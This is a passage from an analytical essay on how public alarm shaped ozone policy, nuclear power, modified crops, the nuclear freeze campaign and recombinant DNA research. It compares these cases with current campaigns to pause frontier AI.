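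In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by around the end of the century. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* recounts that in 1988, after a NASA study, DuPont first promised to stop producing CFCs altogether.

The treaty seems to have spurred work on substitutes, rather than confirming a change that industry was already equipped to make in 1987. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987, few patents mentioned the substitutes and the trend was flat. Afterwards, patents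 rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave a rise of about 135%.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its timing doesn't suggest that companies were hiding finished inventions. Dugoua found that patenting climbed gradually, whereas companies with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. According to an account on the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, progress on alternatives had been making political action easier since long before Montreal. Both can be right, because cheap alternatives for sprays existed in the 1970s, while the compounds for refrigerators were known to chemists but still needed years of testing.

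Dugoua also found that patents rose about as much for substitutes that never went into consumer appliances, so worried shoppers probably did not drive this research directly. Worry seems instead to have given governments a reason to regulate and producers a reason to expect regulation.

Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the international effort, report that by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The amounts in the atmosphere had peaked and were falling, and they expected the ozone layer to recover during this century. One group of replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase those down too. This is still the closest public alarm about a technology has come to a clear success, though it took a second scare and an international treaty, more than a decade after the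 boycott.

### Why America stopped ordering reactors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation but frightened the country. American utilities had already placed their last reactor orders of the century by 1978, although many people blame the accident for ending the construction of American nuclear power stations. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected since the oil crisis of 1973, borrowing had become expensive, and building costs were already climbing.

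Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the costs of 107 American plants. The cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although planners usually assume that a design gets cheaper as builders repeat it. The pattern held even within a single design. The first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs that builders used most.

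Costs rose less in other countries, which suggests that the cause was partly political. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Japan and several other countries, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. One of the three argued in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, that costs escalated dramatically only in the United States, where they soared after Three Mile Island for the roughly one-third of the fleet still under construction.

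Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out the interest builders pay during construction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to this omission and accused them of using data selectively, for example by ignoring problems with the French figures. Overnight costs miss part of the effect of alarm, because lawsuits, protests and changing rules do much of their damage through delay, and builders pay interest for twice as long on a plant that takes twice as long to build.

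#### How much was regulation to blame?

Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of one widely used reactor design into 61 items and traced them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase in cost. These cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and administration, rather than the steel, concrete and labour that go into the plant itself. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, cites this figure to argue that reactors became so expensive because of regulation, which had been tightening since the late 1960s.

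But 72% is the share of one kind of spending, which things other than regulation could also have increased. An American government account from 1988 lists the rapid spread of safety rules first among the causes and describes builders redoing finished work as requirements changed, but it also mentions low morale and designs that reached the site too late. In a survey of workers at six plants, skilled labourers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the wasted time.

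Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of that rise to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, about 30% to research and redesign, and the remaining 40% or so to declining performance that rules did not directly require. The 30% for interference probably understates the total effect of safety concerns, because engineers made some of the design changes for safety reasons. The containment building also made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the estimate can't be extended to the whole plant.

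Regulation also had causes other than public alarm. Regulators learned about dangers from engineers and from accidents, and Three Mile Island exposed real faults in how operators ran reactors. The amount of steel and concrete that American workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, which suggests the accident and the response to it made reactors harder to build. Reported building costs stayed stable from 1980 to 2011 in Japan, where the government supported the industry, but recent reactors in Finland and France have also run far over budget. Alarm probably helped end American reactor building by adding costs and delays to an industry already in trouble, though no study has isolated how much it contributed.

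### What the shutdowns cost

Germany is a cleaner test because its government closed working reactors for political reasons. Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s, and a government that included the Green Party agreed around 2000 to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newer reactors. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and in the following weeks about 250,000 Germans marched against nuclear power. Within months the government had permanently closed eight of its seventeen reactors and restored the target of closing them all by 2022. The last ones shut in April 2023. The cost and condition of the German reactors had not changed, so the reversal is hard to explain without public alarm.

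Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. They used hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations to train a machine-learning model to predict each station's output, then ran the model with and without the phase-out. By comparing the results, they found that coal-fired power and net imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity.

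German coal use stayed roughly constant over those years, while the country more than doubled its renewable power capacity. The claim is that coal use would have fallen if the reactors had kept running. Burning the extra coal released fine particles and other pollutants that shorten the lives of people who breathe them.

A working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* values the harm from pollution at $8.7 billion, or about $8 million per death. When Jarvis and colleagues published the study in 2022, they lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. The published study still found that the phaseout had a cost, but the $12 billion figure is out of date.

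Jarvis and colleagues considered the main benefit that a defender of the phase-out could cite, a lower chance of catastrophe, and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the benefits to exceed the costs. A rough calculation shows why. The world's reactors have had two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in nearly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every thousand years. If such a disaster cost €200 billion, roughly what the Japanese government has estimated for Fukushima, closing the ten reactors would save an expected €0.2 billion a year. Even if German reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, the saving would be €2 billion a year, still below the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

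A better objection is that the political forces that wanted reactors closed also pushed for wind and solar subsidies. Jarvis and colleagues reasonably held renewables constant to isolate the effect of the closures. But if the anti-nuclear movement sped up the growth of renewables, its total effect on air pollution was less harmful than that of the closures alone, and might even have been beneficial. The movement could presumably have had the renewables and kept the reactors, closing coal plants first, but 81% of Germans surveyed in 2015 supported the phase-out.

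#### Japan after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that electricity prices rose as a result, people used less electricity, and more people died during very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The researchers estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

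In their research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues include in that comparison an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They say deaths from higher prices probably exceeded that total within four years, if their estimates for the places they studied hold for the whole country. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), the academic journal version, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison from its abstract.

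The comparison was a poor test of the shutdown anyway, because the accident had already happened and closing other reactors could not prevent any of its deaths. The right comparison is with the deaths from future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, which nobody can count directly. Counting evacuation deaths among the accident's deaths also needs a caveat, because they came from a precaution. Officials had to decide on the evacuation before they knew how much radiation would escape, but the ratio of 1,232 to 130 suggests that they moved too many frail people too hastily.

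*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) raises a different difficulty by examining whether the electricity-saving targets the government set after Fukushima made extreme temperatures more deadly. Some people may have turned off their heating or air conditioning because officials asked them to, whatever the price of electricity. Any resulting deaths would still follow from the shutdown, but the government could have prevented them more easily, by telling elderly people to ignore the appeal. Despite these weaknesses, the Japanese and German studies both find that closing reactors led to deaths, mostly among people who would never know why they had become ill.

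### Modified crops in Europe

Scientists make genetically modified crops by altering a plant's genes in the laboratory, for instance so that it resists insects or tolerates a weedkiller. The European Union (EU) approved several in the 1990s, with the last approval for planting in October 1998, and then approved no new modified food or crop until May 2004. Several national governments made it clear that they would block approvals, and officials let the applications pile up, although no law required the halt.

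Public hostility was a major cause of the halt. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation, attributed it to popular opposition and to doubts about whether existing regulation was good enough. Scientists generally agreed that the crops posed no risk to food safety or the environment, but many Europeans distrusted official reassurances. British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until 1996, when scientists linked "mad cow disease" to human deaths. The United States had no comparable opposition movement or halt, and farmers there planted the same crops on a huge scale.

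In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its panel found that the EU had in practice been operating a general moratorium on approving modified crops, according to the legal database InforMEA. A trade report reposted by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale gives the panel's dates for the moratorium as June 1999 to August 2003. By the time the WTO confirmed its ruling, the EU had decided on ten applications and was reviewing more than thirty others, according to *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, published by the EU's research news service, CORDIS.

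The end of the halt did not bring modified crops to European fields. Reuters reported that most approvals were for importing crops to process into food and animal feed, and that only a handful had ever covered planting. The new laws of 2004 required companies to label modified food and trace it through the supply chain. Opponents had wanted to keep these crops out of European fields and to be able to avoid them in shops, and they largely got both. They won much less for the environment as a whole, because European livestock kept eating modified soya grown in the Americas.

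#### Research, and farmers elsewhere

Field trials of modified crops in the EU fell by 87% between 1998 and 2003, according to a European Commission investigation reported in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003). Companies run many such trials to prepare applications, so the fall isn't surprising when nobody was approving them. The damage may have gone beyond field trials. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on genomics at Edinburgh University, warned that multinational companies would probably move their research headquarters away if they saw no European market and their staff faced public hostility. The 87% figure doesn't show how much of the research moved and how much ended.

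An American official, who represented one side in the lawsuit, blamed the moratorium for a "chilling effect" on the adoption of these crops and feared that restrictions would spread to Africa and China, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU loses GM foods ruling*. The world's planted area of modified crops roughly tripled during the halt, so Europe didn't stop the technology, but it did influence countries and companies that sold to Europeans. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a famine, partly to protect its exports. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a modified wheat after North American farmers worried about losing foreign customers.

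People disagree most bitterly about golden rice. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of that vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children in poor countries every year, and many of them die. Supporters say campaigners and excessive regulation kept the rice from those children for two decades. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter urging the environmental group Greenpeace to drop its opposition. Greenpeace answered that vitamin supplements and more varied diets already work, and that the rice was an expensive distraction.

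The scientists also had technical problems. Their original rice contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and they didn't produce a much richer version until 2005. Plant breeders then struggled for years to transfer the trait into local varieties without reducing the harvest. These problems explain much of the delay, but not all of it. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippine government approved the rice for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024 after a petition by farmers' groups and Greenpeace. By then the rice was ready, so opponents of the technology were directly responsible for keeping it out of the fields.

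### Why only ozone went well

Agreement on CFCs was easier to reach because few companies made them. The United States had only five producers, and DuPont had more than half of the country's capacity. But the nuclear and seed industries were concentrated too, and their largest companies fought restrictions to the end. DuPont behaved differently because it expected to make money from substitutes for CFCs. Campaigners on frontier AI would have a similar opportunity if some developers expected strict rules to favour a product they could make better than their rivals.

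The determinists point out that having a substitute made nuclear power easier to give up. The same was true of aerosols and modified crops, since a pump could spray deodorant and Europeans could eat ordinary maize. The outcome of giving up a technology depends on what people use instead, though campaigners tend to compare the technology they fear with its absence. Pump sprays harm nobody, but smoke from a coal power station kills people every year the station runs, even without an accident. Replacing modified maize with ordinary maize did little harm in Europe, where food was plentiful, but it also prevented little harm if the scientific consensus was right. Giving up golden rice could do much more harm where people lacked vitamin A.

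More visible dangers tended to cause more alarm, but not necessarily more damage. The hole over Antarctica was much easier to picture than a gradual thinning of the ozone layer, and its discovery revived a stalled campaign. Fukushima produced frightening television pictures, while no death in Germany is officially recorded as caused by a reactor closure. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that Germans may simply notice air pollution less than the risk of an accident. Modified crops, however, caused enormous alarm without any visible victims. A visible danger can therefore strengthen a campaign even if the campaign has chosen the wrong target.

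Restricting an activity in one place also moved at least some of it elsewhere. CFC production shifted abroad after the American aerosol ban. Germany bought more electricity from its neighbours, several of which have reactors, and Europe imported the modified soya that its farmers didn't grow. Whether this defeated the purpose of the restrictions depended on where the harm fell. A German who feared an accident next door was safer once the local reactor closed, but CFCs do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they are released. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so manufacturers couldn't escape the rules by moving to one of them and exporting from there. An American pause in frontier AI would have the same weakness as the aerosol ban if developers could continue in another country and sell their systems back to Americans.

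## Did the nuclear freeze campaign change the arms race?

A halt to nuclear weapons by the United States alone would have had the same weakness, and Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed her campaign to avoid it. In 1979 the main American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. That December, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop. In April 1980 her institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, while keeping what they already had.

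Some people who want to halt AI now take the nuclear freeze campaign as their model. The campaign drew enormous crowds, and five years after its largest rally, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about whether the protests contributed much to the treaty.

### From town ballots to Congress

The idea of a freeze was older than the campaign. The United States proposed a partial one in the 1960s, but the Soviet government was behind and feared that a freeze would keep it there. By 1980 the two arsenals were roughly equal, and Forsberg stressed this in her Call. She had also seen how small differences could wreck an agreement. As a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, she learned that talks on the 1963 test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year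 and the Soviets would accept only three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five, according to a book extract published by Macmillan. The treaty they did sign allowed underground tests, and both sides continued them.

Forsberg and a fellow activist planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations and middle America, and to enter electoral politics only at the end. Supporters in western Massachusetts didn't wait and put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. It got 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried, according to Cortright (2022) in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Henry Maar's history of the movement.

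Reagan's officials helped the campaign by talking casually about nuclear war. One said that the country could recover fully in two to four years and that everybody would survive if there were enough shovels. In a Gallup poll of September 1981, 70% of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30% thought the chances were good or that it was certain. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York for a freeze, then the largest demonstration in American history. That autumn, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties held votes on the proposal, which were open to about a third of the American electorate. Arizona was the only state to reject it. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

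The campaign fared much worse in Congress. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, years earlier than the organisers had planned. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 that August, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution it passed was not binding, and members had added so many qualifications that the text contradicted itself. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar measure. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Most of the public agreed with the campaign, but too few people based their vote on the issue to threaten his re-election.

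### Evidence that protest moved Reagan

Reagan's staff took the movement seriously. David Gergen, his communications director, later recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their plans for defence. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that they had worried about the weapons programme's prospects in Congress and about the 1984 election. Memories can be unreliable after seventeen years, but Maar found the same worry in declassified White House memos from the time, written by people who had no reason to flatter peace campaigners.

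These memos prove that the White House feared the movement, but they are far from proof that it gave in. The response they document best is a publicity campaign. McFarlane chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and told them to make speeches against the freeze around the country. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

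The timing of Reagan's shift is better evidence that the campaign won a concession. He had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In April 1982, a month after the Kennedy–Hatfield announcement, he began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on long-range weapons, which opened at the end of June. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), credits protest with helping to push the government into talks, partly through pressure from Congress. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might offer the Soviet leader the abolition of all nuclear weapons. He was linking the offer to political pressure at home, though he had long disliked nuclear weapons and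 may have needed little persuading.

American campaigners can't take credit for the talks on medium-range missiles in Europe, which began in November 1981, when the freeze was still mostly a local movement. European protesters probably did have some influence. According to History News Network, Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted talks soon partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and other European countries.

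Wittner makes a much broader claim, that public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions over sixty years to limit or give up nuclear weapons. Part of his evidence, as summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, is that governments tended to work harder at arms control when the movement was strongest. This correlation is weak evidence of cause, because a frightening international crisis can both lead people to protest and make governments want to negotiate.

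### Strength, money and Gorbachev

Sceptics think the American military buildup did far more than the marches to end the Cold War. A freeze supporter writing for ZNetwork remembered hearing George Bush say that the Russians couldn't keep up with Reagan, and that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers". The Soviet economy was in trouble. But according to the CIA's revised estimates, Soviet military spending stayed roughly constant through the 1980s, so Moscow doesn't seem to have exhausted itself trying to match Reagan. It may have been unable to afford even constant spending, in which case the economy mattered, but the American buildup mattered less than sceptics think.

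The missiles in Europe give the sceptics stronger evidence. According to the Wilson Center, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1977, a mobile missile that NATO governments feared it could use for a first strike. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in western Europe and to offer negotiations about them in the meantime. In November 1981 Reagan offered to deploy none if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, but Moscow refused. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983 despite huge protests, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished all the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

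A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and kept the American ones out, so Moscow would have had little reason to scrap anything. This is the best argument for the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman (2026) revived that description in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a piece for the conservative magazine National Review.

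But the American missiles on their own led the Soviets to walk out of the talks. The Soviet position changed only after Gorbachev became leader. Wittner thinks the peace movement had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him saying in 1988 that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev had a motive to flatter Western campaigners, whose goodwill was useful to him, so what he did is better evidence than what he said. He met leaders of the freeze campaign, and in 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half while the Americans went on testing. Campaigners had asked for this, and it gave him no military advantage.

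NATO's 1979 decision combined a threat with an offer to talk. The sceptics credit the threat, which is compatible with the evidence for the protests, mainly that they made governments take the offer seriously. Neither the threat nor the protests produced a treaty before Gorbachev took office, so he has the best claim to be the indispensable cause. But about three years earlier, Reagan had changed his tone and proposed talks, and the protests are a more plausible cause of that shift than anything that happened in Moscow.

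### What the campaigners got

No freeze was adopted. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing for four years after the New York march and peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Wittner is too generous in writing that by the early 1990s the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and the campaign had secured its objectives. The American navy kept putting new Trident missiles on its submarines throughout the 1990s. The United States did stop making plutonium cores for new warheads in 1989, but that followed an FBI raid on the factory over environmental offences.

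Reagan also adopted much of the movement's language. According to an essay for the Foreign Policy Association, he "neatly took the wind out of the sails of the peace movement" by embracing disarmament, and people lost sight of the narrower goal of ending production. Cortright, who ran one of the main American disarmament groups at the time, says Reagan had co-opted the freeze message by the 1984 campaign. Reagan's speeches may have satisfied voters who would otherwise have demanded more.

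The clearest effects on weapons came from narrower campaigns that ran alongside the freeze. A five-year lobbying effort helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50 and cancel a scheme to move them around the deserts of Utah and Nevada, where ranchers and the Mormon Church also objected. In 1992, after years of work by freeze campaigners and their allies, Congress cut off money for nuclear tests. Forsberg had warned against "single weapon" campaigns because most of the public avoided their technical arguments. She was probably right that they couldn't draw a crowd like the one at the freeze rally in Central Park, but Congress found it easier to stop a single missile than the whole arms race.

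The kinds of weapons may have mattered more than their number. The superpowers had more than 15,000 long-range warheads between them in December 1982, and *The best point about the freeze*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that a few thousand more or fewer would hardly affect world peace. It supported a freeze because a freeze might block accurate new weapons built to destroy the other side's missiles, and such weapons tempt both sides to fire first in a crisis. By that standard, the 1987 treaty was a real gain because it removed missiles that could reach their targets within minutes.

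A scholar of the movement calls the outcome "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible" in *Froze and Reversed the Arms Race, June 12 anniversary* (2022), a post on the blog Politics Outdoors. The campaigners never got a freeze, but they got arms cuts that their proposal had only promised for later. It is reasonable to think the campaign made the talks start sooner and increased support for them in Congress, but the evidence doesn't support giving it most of the credit for the treaty.

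### Borrowing the model for AI

In *Freeze AI!*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) urges people who want to stop companies from replacing humans with machines to copy the freeze campaign. He admires Forsberg's demand because it was simple and ambitious and applied to both sides. It united retired admirals with Hollywood celebrities, and labour unions with advocates of balanced budgets. Rothman regards the people borrowing this model as the most dogmatic opponents of AI. Lovely is right that the freeze built an unusually broad coalition, but Krauthammer questioned whether the policy made strategic sense, and the size of the crowds isn't evidence that it did.

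Irreplaceable has borrowed the most from the freeze campaign. The group launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate campaigns, and called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". On its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, it says that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This omits the seventeen months after the march, when relations got worse, the new missiles arrived and the talks collapsed.

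The group has three general demands, which Irreplaceable calls "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The first two are for public control over how AI is used and a fair share of the economy. The slowdown would prevent the development of systems that threaten human existence, which is narrower than the halt to all frontier development that the group's December campaign demands. *Our Plan* sets out stages much like Forsberg's: recruit supporters in 2026, build a coalition in 2027, make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 elections and have binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030. Phil Aroneanu, the group's director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. That requires a pause well before the laws. The plan sets no earlier date for one, and three more years of development is a long time if frontier AI is as dangerous as the group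 believes.

The AI movement is also much smaller so far. PauseAI (2026), a group that wants an international pause, said its February march in London, with just over 300 people, was the largest protest specifically about AI up to then. The cryptocurrency news site Protos, in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week, doesn't disclose its donors and employs a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that warns of human extinction. A sceptic quoted in the article calls this astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. Protos is openly hostile, and the freeze had professional organisers too. But within about two years of Forsberg's Call, the freeze had active supporters in three-quarters of congressional districts, which no AI group has yet matched.

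#### Counting missiles and counting models

Outsiders could check most of what Forsberg's proposal covered. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, and instruments could detect all but the smallest underground explosions. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country for thirteen years. A large data centre is as easy to photograph as a silo, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But nobody can tell from a photograph whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers can also use better methods to improve a model on the same chips, and they can copy the finished model onto a few disks. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres or to monitoring equipment on the chips, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as frontier development.

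Equality between the two sides may be even harder to reproduce. The Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was behind, and China would have the same reason to refuse one that kept its companies behind American ones. Irreplaceable proposes a freeze through American federal law, with no agreement with another country, so it would be closer to the one-sided moratorium that Forsberg persuaded the peace groups to drop.

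In one way a freeze suits AI better than it suited nuclear weapons. In 1982 each superpower could already destroy the other, and a freeze would have preserved that ability. If the most dangerous AI systems don't exist yet, a halt could prevent them while people kept using the models they have. But *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

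#### Who would have to stop

Governments bought and owned nuclear weapons. Congress could stop a missile by refusing to buy it, which is how it limited the MX. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so to stop it Congress would have to forbid work it doesn't fund. Arms manufacturers made money from the nuclear buildup and lobbied for it, but they had one domestic customer, and few Americans would have noticed a cancelled missile. Many Americans already feel they benefit from AI, and many will soon own shares in the companies that build it. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such offering in history, according to *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, an article on the Macedonian news site Denar relaying a Bloomberg report.

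Yet the heads of these companies have also asked for limits, which no missile maker did in 1982. Two weeks after the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the American government to have the power to halt advanced systems temporarily on safety grounds. But Amodei asked for the power to stop dangerous models, whereas Irreplaceable calls for stopping all frontier models now. A company could sincerely support the first while fighting the second.

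## What does alarm do to a field of research?

Scientists asked for limits on their own work long before the heads of AI companies did. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, several of them pioneers of recombinant DNA, asked colleagues everywhere to stop some of the field's most promising experiments. Nobody had fallen ill, and few people outside biology had heard of the technique. Time's *Doomsday* identified only one precedent, from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to keep atomic data out of German hands.

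### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer genes through the population and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped the project, and Berg held back too (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). By October 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, working with another of Berg's students, had copied frog genes in *E. coli*. Berg's restraint lost his group the credit for being first but didn't delay the field for long.

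In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore and nine others asked their whole field to voluntarily halt two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked only for careful thought about experiments with other animal DNA.

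Many scientists resented the request for a halt, but everybody complied, according to Berg and Singer (1995) in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Both had helped organise the response and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the claim that everybody complied rests largely on trust. The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, despite some loud objections, that most of the work should go ahead under strict rules.

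### How the rules worked

The scientists at Asilomar had almost no data on the risks, so they decided to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated danger, starting strict and adjusting as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) assigned DNA from warm-blooded animals to a higher containment level than most DNA from cold-blooded ones, because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. The scientists deferred a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

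In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines with two scales of containment, one physical and one biological. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes both. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. P3 required negative air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory. The biological scale, from EK1 to EK3, ranked bacteria by how poorly they would survive if they escaped. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required a version so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required animal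 tests to confirm this.

The biological scale redirected research as well as restricting it. It gave biologists a reason to breed bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory, and those at Asilomar agreed to share them freely. Safety then depended partly on the organism itself and less on everyone following laboratory procedures.

#### The Cambridge council

The public got involved in 1976, when Harvard University planned a special laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Crowds filled the city council's hearings, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. That July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments at P3 and P4, and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the halt by three months. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a group of radical scientists in Boston complained that the halt left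 out research at lower levels, which they thought might be more dangerous to residents because it had fewer physical barriers around it.

The council referred the question to a board of residents, none of them research biologists. Its members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, according to Cambridge Day. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. It unanimously recommended letting the research proceed with safeguards, and in February 1977 the council agreed, nine to none. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that Vellucci himself voted yes.

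The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. It also required laboratories to try to detect escaped bacteria in their workers' intestines and banned any experiment that needed containment above the P3 and EK2 levels. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Many biologists had dreaded letting the public decide, but the Cambridge residents who were given time and evidence reached conclusions close to the scientists' own.

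#### The loosening

Congress considered several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but neither house voted on any of them. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes how quickly the rules were then relaxed. NIH revised them in 1978 after finding them needlessly strict, and lowered the containment levels twice in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of all studies used. Baltimore and a colleague wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 in 1982 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Berg and Singer note that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

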